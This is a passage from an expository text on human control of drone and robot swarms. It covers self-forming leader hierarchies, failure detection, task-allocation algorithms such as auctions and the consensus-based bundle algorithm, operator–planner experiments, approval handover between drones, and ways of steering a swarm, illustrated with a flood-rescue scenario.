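A fixed chain cannot work around a missing leader. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and their colleagues have therefore built robots that choose and replace their own leaders. In *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017) began with wheeled robots, 17 centimetres across, that grip one another to form a larger body. One robot, the "brain", makes decisions for the whole body. When two bodies join, the brain of the attaching body gives up its authority to the other body's brain. Robots that detect something pass a summary to their "parent", the next robot towards the brain. The parent combines the summaries it receives, and the brain's commands travel back down the same links.

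In the worst case, a reaction takes

$$2 \times l \times d$$

where $l$ is the length of the longest path from the brain, counted in robots, and $d$ is the delay between neighbours, 100 milliseconds in these robots. The formula gives one second for a ten-robot body with a path length of five. Applied to the three links of the 84-vehicle hierarchy, it would give 0.6 seconds, but 60 drones in single file would need 12. These times assume that messages get through.

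Every robot also stores a description of all the robots below it, so if it loses its parent, it already knows the part of the body it has to lead. Mathews and colleagues tested this with eight physically connected robots in a Y shape. When they simulated a fault in the brain, its three direct subordinates detached, each became the brain of its own part, and the three parts rejoined under a single brain. Because the test was small and the robots were physically connected, it is only a modest start for a flying swarm.

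*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) replaced the physical grip with wireless links. Each robot starts as the brain of a group of one, with a map of the group it should build. When two groups meet, their brains compare a quality score, such as the number of robots in each group. The lower-scoring brain becomes a subordinate of the other, and ties are broken at random. The remaining brain gives each direct subordinate a piece of the map, and that subordinate recruits robots to fill it. Robots can still deviate locally, for instance to drive around an obstacle, without the whole group changing course.

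The researchers tried this indoors with up to 12 real robots, both small quadcopters and wheeled ground robots. In five kinds of mission, the robots formed a hierarchy, crossed an obstacle field, moved through a narrowing passage, chose the larger of two openings and rescued missing members. The researchers ran each mission at least five times, and the robots completed it every time. Simulations of the same missions used up to 75 robots.

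In larger simulations, groups of up to 125 robots always formed the intended hierarchy in time. About 5 per cent of trials ran out of time with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20 per cent did with 220 to 250. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as fully reliable up to 125 robots, a range that would include the flood swarm if its drones behaved like the simulated robots.

### How a replacement takes over

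In the system by Zhu and colleagues, if the robot acting as the brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and keeps the same goals and map. In simulations with 65 robots, in which each robot failed with a probability of one third or two thirds, the remaining robots reorganised in every trial. In tests with real robots, however, when a quadcopter failed, some of the ground robots below it lost their connection to the group. They relied on the quadcopters' cameras to locate other robots, and another ground robot could not replace the missing camera.

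Before a replacement can take over, the other robots have to detect that their leader is gone. Mathews and colleagues use a heartbeat, a signal that the brain sends at regular intervals and each robot passes on. If it stops arriving, the robots directly below the fault act first. Robots further down wait a little longer, so that a whole branch does not break up because of one failure.

The waiting time is harder to choose when messages often go missing. Suppose each of the 60 flood drones expects one heartbeat a second and misses 40 per cent of them at random. If drones give up on their leader after five missed heartbeats in a row, one of them will wrongly declare the leader dead about every three seconds. If they wait for ten, this happens about every four and a half minutes, and if they wait for 15, about every seven hours. But with the longest wait, a real failure leaves the drones without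 a leader for 15 seconds, long enough to fly 150 metres. Unnecessary changes of leader are also wasteful. *A Bio-Inspired Leader-based Energy Management System for Drone Fleets* (2025) reports that lowering the threshold in its scheme increased the number of messages without extending the life of individual drones.

Choosing a leader by group size can cause a swarm to drop the operator's latest order. Suppose the flood swarm splits, and the order to search the eastern bank reaches only the smaller part, with 20 drones. When the parts meet again, the brain of the other 40 takes control because its group is larger, and it may continue with the old plan. The designer could prevent this by numbering the operator's orders and making every brain adopt the order with the highest number before the groups compare sizes. Zhu and colleagues' method allows such a rule because it leaves the measure of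 quality open, but their experiments did not test it. Their robots worked without a remote control station, towards goals that people had set beforehand.

### Does resilience cost control?

Verbruggen writes that decentralised swarms resist disrupted communication best but are less predictable than centralised ones. One can argue more generally that whatever makes a swarm easier to control also makes it easier to break, because an operator needs a point through which every order passes, and the swarm fails when it loses that point.

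An order can enter a consensus swarm through any drone in range and still reach the rest. But a plan that takes the whole swarm into account requires a person or computer to collect the information in one place. Otherwise, each drone decides from what it can learn locally, and the operator finds the swarm somewhat harder to predict.

The second premise holds if the point is a particular vehicle, but not if it is a role that another vehicle can take over. Making it such a role is the main achievement of self-formed hierarchies. Zhu and colleagues claim that their approach combines central coordination with the scalability, flexibility and fault tolerance of a swarm. Their results support this for groups of moderate size, though the cut-off ground robots and the failures above 125 robots show that the combination still has drawbacks. No operator sent orders during the experiments, so they show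 that a swarm can keep its own leader, but not that a person can keep control of the swarm.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, because a swarm that can work without its operator will also carry on when it misses an order, whatever its succession rule.

But designers can use different structures for different tasks. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights near Bordeaux in which flocking emerged from each drone adjusting to others. A separate flight-control system handled take-off and landing and enforced the geofence.

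### Layered supervision in 2026

Several 2026 proposals divide decisions by layer in a similar way, with goals set at the top and movement at the bottom. They have been tested only in simulation, if at all.

Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, put a supervisor on a larger drone, the "mothership". The supervisor assigns destinations and recommends settings such as a speed limit, while each smaller drone chooses its own movements. If the drones lose contact with the mothership, they continue with the last destinations and settings they received. In a two-dimensional simulation with five drones and eight obstacles, the supervised drones finished in 84 time steps, compared with 100 for a similar learned controller without supervision. After one drone was lost, assigning new destinations raised coverage from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent. These are small gains in an easy setting. The researchers also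 ran the drones' software on a small computer suitable for a drone and in a more realistic simulator, but did not test it in flight.

*Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes group commanders between the drones and a top level shared by the groups. If the swarm splits, each part elects its own top-level leader and works from its own copy of the task list. If communication within a group fails as well, each drone falls back on what it learned in training. The design is purely theoretical so far, and Bychkov expects flights with 10 to 30 drones in two to five years.

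He overstates its safety guarantee by calling it unconditional. The protections he lists, such as collision avoidance, the geofence and an emergency return, work on single vehicles. If the flood swarm split in two and each new leader inherited the full allowance of 4 minutes an hour over the hospital's helipad, the drones could block the helipad for 8 minutes an hour without either leader detecting it.

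*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) adds a guard beneath the command structure, close to the motors, that can reject an unsafe command even if the software coordinating the swarm is no longer trustworthy. This would help against dangerous orders from a faulty leader, but not against merely pointless ones. The work uses a digital twin, a software replica of the vehicles, rather than a flying swarm.

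The largest of these simulations has 200 aircraft. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that develops the system, describes a planning layer that selects a course of action, an action layer that turns it into short-term movements, and a navigation layer that carries them out. Fixed rules reject a course if it needs more aircraft or radio links than are available. The operator is supposed to set goals and limits and approve important actions. In the prototype, the software follows a course it is given and does not yet choose one itself.

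In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful simulated missions from 56 to 70 per cent, but it also raised the share with at least one collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The software penalises closeness between aircraft but can trade that penalty against other aims, so it sets no strict limit on how close they can get. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and name a hard, independently checked separation limit as the next step.

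## Dividing the work between operator and swarm

A command structure determines which machine makes a decision, but some decisions should stay with the person. Function allocation divides decisions between the person and the machines, while task allocation determines which vehicle does which task. If the flood operator asks for a closer look at a school roof and the swarm sends drone 17, the person has decided that the school matters and the machines have chosen the drone. If the operator picks drone 17 by hand, the person has also done the task allocation.

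### Which decisions the person keeps

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a research system that explicitly divides work this way. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, identifies whatever the vehicles find, and must approve any use of a weapon. The machines decide which vehicle does each task, in what order and along which path. They also decide on their own when to refuel. The operator cannot give orders to individual vehicles.

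The work is divided this way because a computer can schedule in seconds what would take people minutes or hours, while people are better at recognising patterns and setting new goals. The planner is also limited in how far ahead it can plan, because its calculation grows exponentially with the length of the path. In the experiment, each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead when searching and tended to stay near its current position. An operator who suspected that something was hidden in a far corner could create a search task there, and the planner would then choose a vehicle to send.

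Some evidence suggests that operators should leave the details to the swarm. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) cites a simulated foraging experiment in which simple swarms working alone did better than swarms whose low-level actions a person controlled. People were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings, and a flooded town is one example of these.

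### The assignment problem

In its simplest form, task allocation is an assignment problem. Let $v_{ij}$ be the value of sending vehicle $i$ to task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the vehicle goes and 0 if it doesn't. The planner looks for the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each task}, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each vehicle}$$

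Each vehicle can be assigned at most one task, and each task at most one vehicle. The value of an assignment might combine the chance of finding people with the battery charge the flight uses. Whoever chooses that formula makes some of the operator's decisions in advance.

Gerkey and Matarić's 2004 taxonomy sorts allocation problems by whether a vehicle can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one vehicle or several, and whether the planner assigns only the next task or a whole sequence. The formula above covers the easiest combination, in which each vehicle does one task at a time, each task needs one vehicle, and the planner assigns only the next task.

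Suppose two flood drones are free and two sites need a visit. Drone A has a full battery. Drone B is low on charge and could spend only a moment at site 2, which is further away.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 9 |
| Drone B | 9 | 1 |

A central optimiser collects all four values on one computer and compares complete assignments. Sending A to site 1 and B to site 2 is worth 11, while the reverse is worth 18, so the computer chooses the reverse. Giving up site 1 loses only 1 for A but would lose 8 for B.

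With 60 drones and 60 sites there are about $8 \times 10^{81}$ complete assignments, far too many to compare one by one. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, can still find the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of drones. For 60 drones that is on the order of 216,000 steps, which a laptop does in well under a second. It is harder to collect the 3,600 values, one for each drone and site pairing, in one place over a poor radio network and keep them up to date.

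### Auctions and the bundle algorithm

In a greedy auction, each drone bids its value for each site. The highest bid wins, and the auction repeats with the remaining drones and sites. If drone A wins site 1 with a bid of 10, and drone B is left with site 2, which it values at 1, the total is 11. Swapping the two drones would give 18, but the auction never revisits an assignment, even when the winning drone would be almost as valuable at another site.

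If no value is negative, the greedy total is at least half the optimum. Each winning pair rules out at most two pairs of the best assignment, one with the same drone and one with the same site. Neither can be worth more than the winning pair, or it would have won first. The total can be exactly half. Suppose drone A is worth 10 at either site, and drone B is worth 10 at site 1 and nothing at site 2. If the tie-break sends A to site 1, the total is 10 instead of 20.

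The auction so far still needs an auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer and let each vehicle hold several tasks in a "bundle". Their consensus-based bundle algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. Each vehicle builds its bundle by repeatedly adding the task that most improves its own plan. Its bid for a task is the size of that improvement.
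2. Neighbours exchange the highest bids they know of and who made them. A vehicle that finds itself outbid gives up the task. It also gives up every task it added later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would be doing the lost task as well.

The phases repeat until nothing changes. The vehicles exchange bids, so none of them needs the others' destinations or the reasons for their bids.

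If A and B may hold only one task each, both start by bidding for site 1. After they compare bids, B gives up site 1 and takes site 2, and the total is again 11. If bundles may hold two tasks, and visiting site 2 after site 1 would add 7 to A's plan, A also outbids B for site 2. The total is then 17, but A does all the work while B is idle. Site 2 is also not visited until after site 1, which the operator might mind a great deal if people are in the water there.

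Choi and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an assignment without conflicts, and that the assignment's total score is at least half of the best possible. The proofs' main condition on the scoring scheme is diminishing returns, meaning that a task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on another one. This fails if, for example, a picture of a house from the north is useless without one from the south. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, vehicles do other tasks. A vehicle can bid on such a task optimistically, assuming that some vehicle will take the other task, or pessimistically, only after one has taken it.

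The network must also be connected, as for the consensus rule. Opposite corners of the district are 14 links apart, so with one exchange a second, two drones there could each list itself as the winner of the same site for up to 14 seconds. If the swarm splits in two and separates them, the conflict can last until both arrive. According to Choi and colleagues, vehicles with different information about the situation still end up without conflicts, but a drone with an outdated map will bid too high or too low, and the swarm will settle on a worse plan.

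### Response thresholds

Some swarms have no bids at all. In the response-threshold rule, which comes from models of how social insects divide their work, a vehicle takes up a task with probability

$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + q^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the stimulus and $q$ is the vehicle's threshold. If the two are equal, the probability is one half. A lower threshold makes the vehicle more ready to respond.

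If the values in the table are the stimuli and both drones have a threshold of 5, A responds to site 1 with a probability of 0.80 and B with a probability of 0.76. If each decides without knowing what the other has done, both fly to site 1 about 61 per cent of the time, and neither does about 5 per cent of the time. B responds to site 2 with a probability of only 0.04. Designers usually let the stimulus grow while a task goes unattended, and once the stimulus at site 2 reaches 5, B responds to it half the time.

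Like other emergent coordination, the rule needs little radio communication. A swarm of sixty drones can tolerate some duplicated trips, but the rule is a poor method for two drones because one wasted trip occupies half the swarm.

### What the operator can see and correct

| Method | Total in the example | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central optimiser | 18 | The whole plan before any drone leaves | Any value or any pairing |
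| Greedy auction | 11 | Each winning bid | The list of sites, the scoring, a minimum bid |
| Bundle algorithm | 11 | The winners, once the bids have settled | The same, if the change reaches every drone |
| Response threshold | Varies | Where the drones are heading | Stimuli and thresholds |

An operator who can see the plan may still not notice that it is a poor one. In the system that Cummings, How and colleagues tested, a schedule display let operators compare the current plan with the planner's latest proposal and with a version of their own. It showed how much area each plan would search and what share of the tasks at each priority level it would assign. The plans worth 11 and 18 would look much the same on this display, because both assign both sites. A button also lit up when the planner had found a plan at least 10 per cent better than the current one. The plan worth 18 is 64 per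 cent better than the plan worth 11, but the button would stay dark if the planner's algorithm could not find it.

A minimum bid would help more. If the auction rejects any bid below 5, B cannot take site 2, and the site appears on the operator's screen as unassigned. The operator can then ask for site 2 first, so A goes there and B takes site 1. This works only if somebody chose a sensible minimum beforehand.

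### Experiments with automated schedulers

Cummings, How and colleagues measured what a person adds to such a planner. Each of 31 participants supervised four simulated vehicles in three ten-minute sessions. The vehicles had to search an area, track moving targets and, with the operator's approval, destroy hostile ones. The bundle algorithm assigned the tasks and could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. It could have offered an improved plan about every 10 seconds, but the researchers had it prompt the operator only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session.

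Only nine participants followed the instruction to examine the new plans when prompted, and they changed about 30 per cent of those plans. The researchers compared these nine with one person who played a perfectly obedient operator over 27 sessions, accepting every plan and never adding a search.

| Measure | Nine collaborating operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30 per cent more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 |
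| Targets found | More at every interval, by up to 50 per cent |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The pattern is plausible. People helped when the task required guessing where to look, and added nothing when the machine had only to follow a rule or calculate quickly. But the 50 per cent figure is biased in favour of human operators because it includes only the nine best performers of the 31. It does not show whether an average operator beats the planner or gets in its way. Some of the advantage in area searched may also have come from repairing damage caused by the prompts. The obedient operator's vehicles searched more as the interval grew longer, probably because they spent less time on newly released tasks.

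Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) probably drew on the same sessions for *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, but they report less favorable results. Rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and forced rapid replans increased their own workload and reduced the vehicles' performance. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better.

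If the wrong interval between prompts does harm, one remedy is to let operators choose it. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that set the interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with the dial initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but many stayed at the initial setting. The median setting over a session remained 30 or 45 seconds when the dial started there, but fell to 93 when it started at 120, and the researchers suggest that operators were bored.

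Sessions that began at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the least time tracking them. The reason is unclear. Neither the average time between operators' actual replans nor their workload differed significantly between the starting intervals, and the average dial setting did not correlate with performance. Perhaps the early prompts broke the operators' concentration even when they did not act on them, but the experiment can't confirm that. It does show that a default setting matters even if the operator is free to change it.

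Operators can also correct the planner by changing its goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues split 30 people among three versions of the planner. One version had fixed goals. Another let the operator choose one of five priorities, such as covering area or saving fuel. The third allowed any combination of the five. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, and in one, new orders arrived every five minutes.

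The people who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than either of the other groups, and they rated their own performance and confidence highest. They did not search significantly more area or find significantly more targets, but with 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Knowing the situation better is still useful to a person who has to take over when something goes wrong.

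A priority that the operator switched off kept a weight of 0.05 in the planner's scoring formula, so the vehicles would still pursue it if they had no higher-scoring task. The exception was destroying hostile targets, whose weight dropped to zero so that the planner would not schedule an attack without permission. Any action that needs consent should have zero weight until the operator gives it, because with 60 drones there will nearly always be one with no higher-scoring task.

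An operator's changes may also look like errors when they are not. Clare, Cummings and colleagues recount an earlier study in which six people planned missions for several drones under instructions to maximise target value and minimise time. Plans scored best on those two measures when people could not alter the planner's weights. In interviews, participants explained that they had also considered things like risk, which the measures left out.

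All these experiments are more than a decade old and involved at most a handful of vehicles. Planners are faster now, which makes the rate of prompting a bigger problem, because a planner that can produce a new plan every second can also interrupt the operator that often.

### Who changes the division during a mission

The division of work need not stay fixed, and Hussein and Abbass distinguish three arrangements for changing it. In adaptable autonomy, the operator decides when the swarm should do more or less on its own. In adaptive autonomy, the machine decides, for instance when it estimates that the operator is overloaded. In a mixed-initiative system, the operator and the machine share the decision, perhaps with the machine acting alone only when there is no time to consult the operator.

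Adaptable autonomy keeps authority with the operator, but adjusting the level of autonomy is an extra task when the operator has the least time for it. Adaptive autonomy removes that task by having the machine set how much authority the operator has. If the flood software takes over identifying people in the pictures because the operator looks busy, an operator who doesn't notice the change may assume that nobody has been found.

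Results are mixed even for the measurement that should trigger the change. Hussein and Abbass report that a system that adapted to air traffic controllers' workload kept their mental load from becoming very high or very low. In another air traffic control experiment, people performed better when the software judged their workload from brain signals alone than when it also used task complexity, apparently because nobody knew how to combine the two measures well.

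Handing a task back to the operator is harder than taking it away. An operator who has not looked at the eastern bank for ten minutes needs time to learn what has happened there, and is likely to make errors in the meantime. Hussein and Abbass list this among open problems, and hope that computer models of operators can replace some expensive experiments. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not test a system, so it is weak support for letting software decide when to relieve a swarm operator. For the flood, it would be safer if the software suggested each change and made it only after the operator agreed, except in a few emergencies that the operator had listed before take-off.

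### When another drone inherits an approval

Suppose the operator approves a search of Mill Street from a height of 60 metres. If the drone assigned to the search finds nobody, it may mark the street as clear, and the rescue boats will skip it. The drone that wins the task has a camera that resolves 2 centimetres per pixel from that height, so a person half a metre across spans 25 pixels. Halfway down the street, the drone falls into the water. The swarm passes the task to a neighbouring drone whose camera resolves 8 centimetres per pixel, so the same person spans about six. The second drone finds nobody and marks the street as clear.

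Vehicles in a self-repairing swarm are supposed to take over one another's tasks. In the system that Cummings, How and colleagues describe, the operator approves a set of tasks, and the vehicles may then swap them without further approval. Swaps are meant to leave the quality of the plan unchanged, but the planner does not account for uncertainty about a vehicle's health or capabilities. The experiments measured area, targets and workload, but did not test whether operators noticed which vehicle had taken over a task.

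One could argue that the approval belongs to the task, because the operator never chose the first drone and may not have known which one it was. But the operator did rely on a camera that could show a person on a roof. The approval should therefore pass to any drone that meets the conditions the operator relied on, which means that the software has to record those conditions along with the approval. It should lapse in these cases:

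- The replacement does not meet the recorded conditions. The neighbour could match 2 centimetres per pixel by descending to 15 metres, but that might break the minimum height, and it would see a strip only a quarter as wide as from 60 metres.
- The first drone may have failed because of the task. If it hit a cable across Mill Street, the next drone will meet the same cable.
- The situation has changed, or a time limit has passed. A street that was safe to skip at 14:00 may be under water at 15:00.
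- The action is hard to undo, and the operator did not explicitly allow a substitute.

Each replacement must meet the original conditions. If the software allows each drone to be up to 10 per cent worse than the one it replaces, five successive replacements can reduce the standard to 59 per cent of what the operator approved, even though each one follows the rule. An auction can enforce the original standard with a minimum bid, provided bids reflect camera quality.

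Asking the operator after every swap would be simpler, but it would take up the operator's time and delay the drones. If drones swap two tasks a minute and each request takes 20 seconds to read and answer, the operator spends 40 seconds of every minute on requests. If the requests arrive at random, each also waits an average of 20 seconds before the operator gets to it, so the replacement drone hovers for an average of 40 seconds. If the software checks the conditions and refers only one swap in five to the operator, the requests take up 8 seconds a minute and there is almost no queue.

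Frequent requests may also make the operator's answers worthless. The obedient operator in the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues usually accepted a plan in less than half a second, because the role required no thought. An operator tired from answering many requests might respond almost as quickly.

The swarm can avoid many requests for approval by acting first and having the results confirmed later. For example, a replacement drone can fly down a street at once and send its pictures, since this does no harm. The street stays marked as unconfirmed until the operator has looked at the pictures or a drone with a better camera has flown over. The operator can check several such streets together. This does not work for dropping a life raft, because the raft could hit a swimmer and a later check could not undo the injury. The replacement drone has to wait for approval before dropping one,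 even if the person in the water has to wait too.

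## Four ways to steer a swarm

In their survey, Kolling and colleagues sort the orders an operator can give a swarm into four kinds. The operator can switch the swarm to another behaviour, change the parameters of the current one, drive a few selected leaders, or alter the environment the vehicles react to. Many systems combine several of these.

### Switching behaviours

The swarm carries a library of behaviours, such as "spread out", "gather" and "hold position". The operator picks one, and every vehicle follows the local rules for that behaviour until the next order. When the river rises, the flood operator might send "follow the water's edge". Four bits can identify any of 16 behaviours, so the order uses almost no radio bandwidth.

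The operator can order only behaviours that are in the library. If nobody programmed "follow the water's edge", the operator has to approximate it with existing behaviours.

An order that reaches only some of the drones can be worse than no order. At the 60 per cent delivery rate that Phillips and colleagues measured, one broadcast would reach about 36 of the 60 drones, and the other 24 would continue the old search. If the losses are independent, sending the order five times misses less than one drone on average. Kolling and colleagues add that the operator has to know what each behaviour looks like to choose well, and also has to choose the right moment.

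### Changing parameters

The operator can also keep the same behaviour and change one of its settings, such as the flying speed or the distance between neighbours. Suppose the flood drones hover about 450 metres apart and the operator halves the spacing to get overlapping pictures. The swarm then covers only about a quarter of the district, because the area per drone falls with the square of the spacing. If every drone uses the same setting, the operator cannot have close spacing around the hospital and wide spacing elsewhere.

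Changing a parameter may also have an unexpected effect. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) describes two drones that hover 100 metres apart and receive a new target separation of 50 metres. Both accelerate towards each other at 10 metres per second squared until they reach 10 metres per second. After three seconds they are 50 metres apart, but still flying towards each other at full speed. Even if they brake at once, they stop only 40 metres apart. They then back away and overshoot in the other direction, and their separation keeps swinging between 40 and 60 metres. If the operator halves the acceleration, perhaps hoping for smoother flight, the separation swings between 30 and 70 metres.

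Two drones could avoid swinging back and forth by predicting when to brake and doing so early. Saffre and colleagues consider that calculation almost impossible for dozens of drones that push and pull one another, but this may be too pessimistic. A braking force that grows with the speed at which two drones approach each other usually damps the swings without any prediction.

In their simulations, 36 drones arranged themselves around a stationary leader. With an acceleration of 10 or 15 metres per second squared, they formed a nearly regular hexagonal grid. At 5, the outer rings dissolved into a cloud. A high target speed combined with low acceleration made the drones roam in complicated orbits. The operator could thus switch the swarm from an orderly survey to a wandering search by broadcasting a few numbers, but would have to know beforehand which combinations produce which behaviour.

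The same parameter values can even produce different behaviours. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups in which separation, alignment and cohesion each apply in a different zone around a member. The group may circle in a ring or fly in parallel, depending on the widths of the zones and the starting positions. An operator who sets the widths for parallel flight may therefore get a ring. When the survey appeared in 2015, no study had shown a person changing this model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters.

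### Driving leaders

The flood operator could inspect the school by piloting drone 17 there and letting its neighbours follow. The operator steers one vehicle, much as with an ordinary drone, but has to pay attention throughout and needs a link with little delay.

How well the others follow depends partly on whether they can recognise the leader. If they can, they copy its heading; otherwise they follow the average heading of their neighbours, which the leader only shifts. For example, if a drone has six neighbours, five flying north and the leader flying east at the same speed, their average direction is only about 11 degrees east of north. In the experiments that Kolling and colleagues review, operators had better control with recognisable leaders, but the averaging method did better when there were several leaders and large sensing errors.

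Followers can also get lost. In an early version of the simulation by Saffre and colleagues, drones did not always take the leader's position into account, and some formed isolated clusters. Such clusters were usually temporary once every drone responded to the leader as well as to its two nearest neighbours. That change assumes that every drone always receives the leader's position, which the flood radio does not ensure. If the leader crashes, the outcome depends on the swarm's rules of succession.

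### Why one leader may not be enough

Even with perfect radio, one leader cannot always put its followers where the operator wants them. Suppose a leader flies along a street with one follower on each side of it in the line. Let $u$ be the leader's position, which the operator controls, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the positions of the followers. Each follower moves towards the leader at a speed proportional to its distance from it:

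$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = u - x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = u - x_2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates $u$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1 - x_2) = -(x_1 - x_2)$$

The gap between the followers therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$ whatever the operator does. If one unit of time is ten seconds and the followers start 100 metres apart, they are 37 metres apart after ten seconds and 5 metres apart after thirty. The operator can use the joystick to move their average position up and down the street, but cannot send one follower to the school and the other to the hospital.

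Real drones would keep a safe distance, for instance by aiming for points 20 metres on either side of the leader. The gap between them then settles at 40 metres, again regardless of how the leader moves. To change the gap, the operator has to change the 20-metre offset, which is a parameter.

The cause is symmetry. Swapping the two followers would leave the network unchanged, so every command affects both in the same way. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues studied how a network's layout affects what its leaders can do when the other vehicles follow consensus-like rules, in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009). Symmetry about a single leader is enough to make the network uncontrollable, a condition that *Further analysis on structure and spectral properties of symmetric graphs* (2022) sets out formally. "Uncontrollable" means that the leader cannot bring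 about some arrangements by any movement, although it may still control many others.

*Controlling consensus in networks with symmetries* (2020) proves a more general result. If some members can be swapped without changing the network or the way the command enters it, the command can only produce arrangements in which those members match. In a line with 29 drones on each side of the leader, each drone must therefore match its counterpart on the other side.

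One remedy is to put the leader at the end of the line. *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (2012) cites a result that a single leader can control at least as many independent combinations of positions as there are different distances from it, counted in links. At the end of a line, every vehicle is at a different distance, so the leader can in principle produce any arrangement. For example, if the leader flies east and then turns sharply back west, the near follower turns around while the far one is still heading east.

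However, this arrangement lasts only a moment. When the leader stops, both followers close up on it again. Controllability in this sense means being able to reach an arrangement at a chosen instant, but an operator who wants drones to stay at the school and the hospital also needs to be able to hold the arrangement.

A second leader can hold the followers apart. If the leaders hover at 0 and 300 metres with two followers between them, and each follower moves towards both its neighbours, the followers settle at 100 and 200 metres. But the leaders need different commands, because if both copy the same joystick, the whole line gathers at one point. *Strongly uncontrollable network topologies* (Aguilar, 2019) describes networks that remain uncontrollable when all the leaders send the same signal, no matter which members lead.

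Making some vehicles move away from others does not necessarily help either. Suppose the second follower heads for $-u$ instead of $u$, so that it goes west when the leader goes east. The operator can now separate the followers but can no longer move them together, because their average position drifts to zero whatever the leader does. *Controllability and Stabilizability Analysis of Signed Consensus Networks* (2017) proves that a symmetric network remains uncontrollable if its members form two camps, with attraction inside each camp and repulsion between them. Other mixtures of attraction and repulsion can restore control.

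Operators can also do without leaders and push every vehicle directly. In Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, each drone first computes its own direction $d$ from its neighbours, and the software then adds the supervisor's input $u$, multiplied by a gain $\alpha$:

$$d' = d + \alpha u$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the swarm ignores the supervisor, and larger values give the supervisor more influence. Sixteen simulated drones failed to get through a narrow gap on their own, but a supervisor using two hand-held virtual-reality controllers guided them through with $\alpha = 5$. This was only a demonstration, with no group of test subjects. The supervisor's input was also not the only difference, because the unguided drones flew in close formation while the guided ones circled.

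### Altering the environment

In the fourth kind of command, the operator changes what the vehicles sense but not the rules they follow. The change is usually virtual, such as a marker on a shared map. In the flood search, a marker over the hospital might make any drone within 300 metres photograph every upper-floor window. The marker would also affect a drone that arrives half an hour later.

Saffre and colleagues propose a patrol system based on a virtual signal. The signal builds up wherever no drone has been for a while and disappears when one visits. Each departing drone heads for places where the signal is strong. The operator can add an area by painting it on the map, or drop a large amount of signal at one spot as a "honeypot". All the drones read and write the same map. If radio contact is poor, some will work from an old copy and keep visiting places the operator has erased.

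The operator cannot choose which drones an attractor draws or exactly how many. A weak one near the hospital might attract no drones, while a strong one might draw half the swarm and leave the eastern bank unsearched. It could also bring drones to the edge of the helipad zone, where most would have to wait outside because of the limit on their combined time in the zone.

A marker keeps working after the operator has forgotten it. Even if boats have evacuated the hospital, passing drones will still stop to photograph its windows. Markers that fade over time avoid this problem, but the operator has to renew any that are still needed. Researchers call these markers virtual pheromones, after the scent trails of insects.

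Kolling and colleagues see an advantage in changing the environment while leaving the rules alone. If designers have established that a certain behaviour will emerge, changing the environment should not necessarily invalidate that result, though they caution that this depends on the kind of marker and on the surroundings. In simulation, operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

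### Selecting groups or placing beacons

The best direct comparison of two kinds of command comes from an experiment with simulated robots. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 32 people, mostly students, collect information with swarms of 50 to 200 robots. Each person used either selection or beacons. With selection, the person drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven behaviours, such as "stop", "come" or "random". With beacons, the person placed a circle on the map, and all the robots inside it adopted the circle's behaviour.

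After 25 minutes of training, each person completed seven five-minute missions on five maps. Objects worth 1 to 50 points appeared at random. Nearby robots collected the points, and an object lost half a point a second while no robot was collecting from it. The robots had to stay in radio contact with a base, either directly or through other robots.

With 100 robots, people averaged 779 points across all the maps using selection and 627 using beacons. A simple program that moved the robots randomly and stopped them at any object they detected averaged 847. On the four maps with obstacles, however, selection averaged 719, the program 695 and beacons 590. The researchers concluded that autonomy did better on open ground but that people adapted better to obstacles.

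They also tested other programs. The table gives the percentage of all available points collected with 100 robots:

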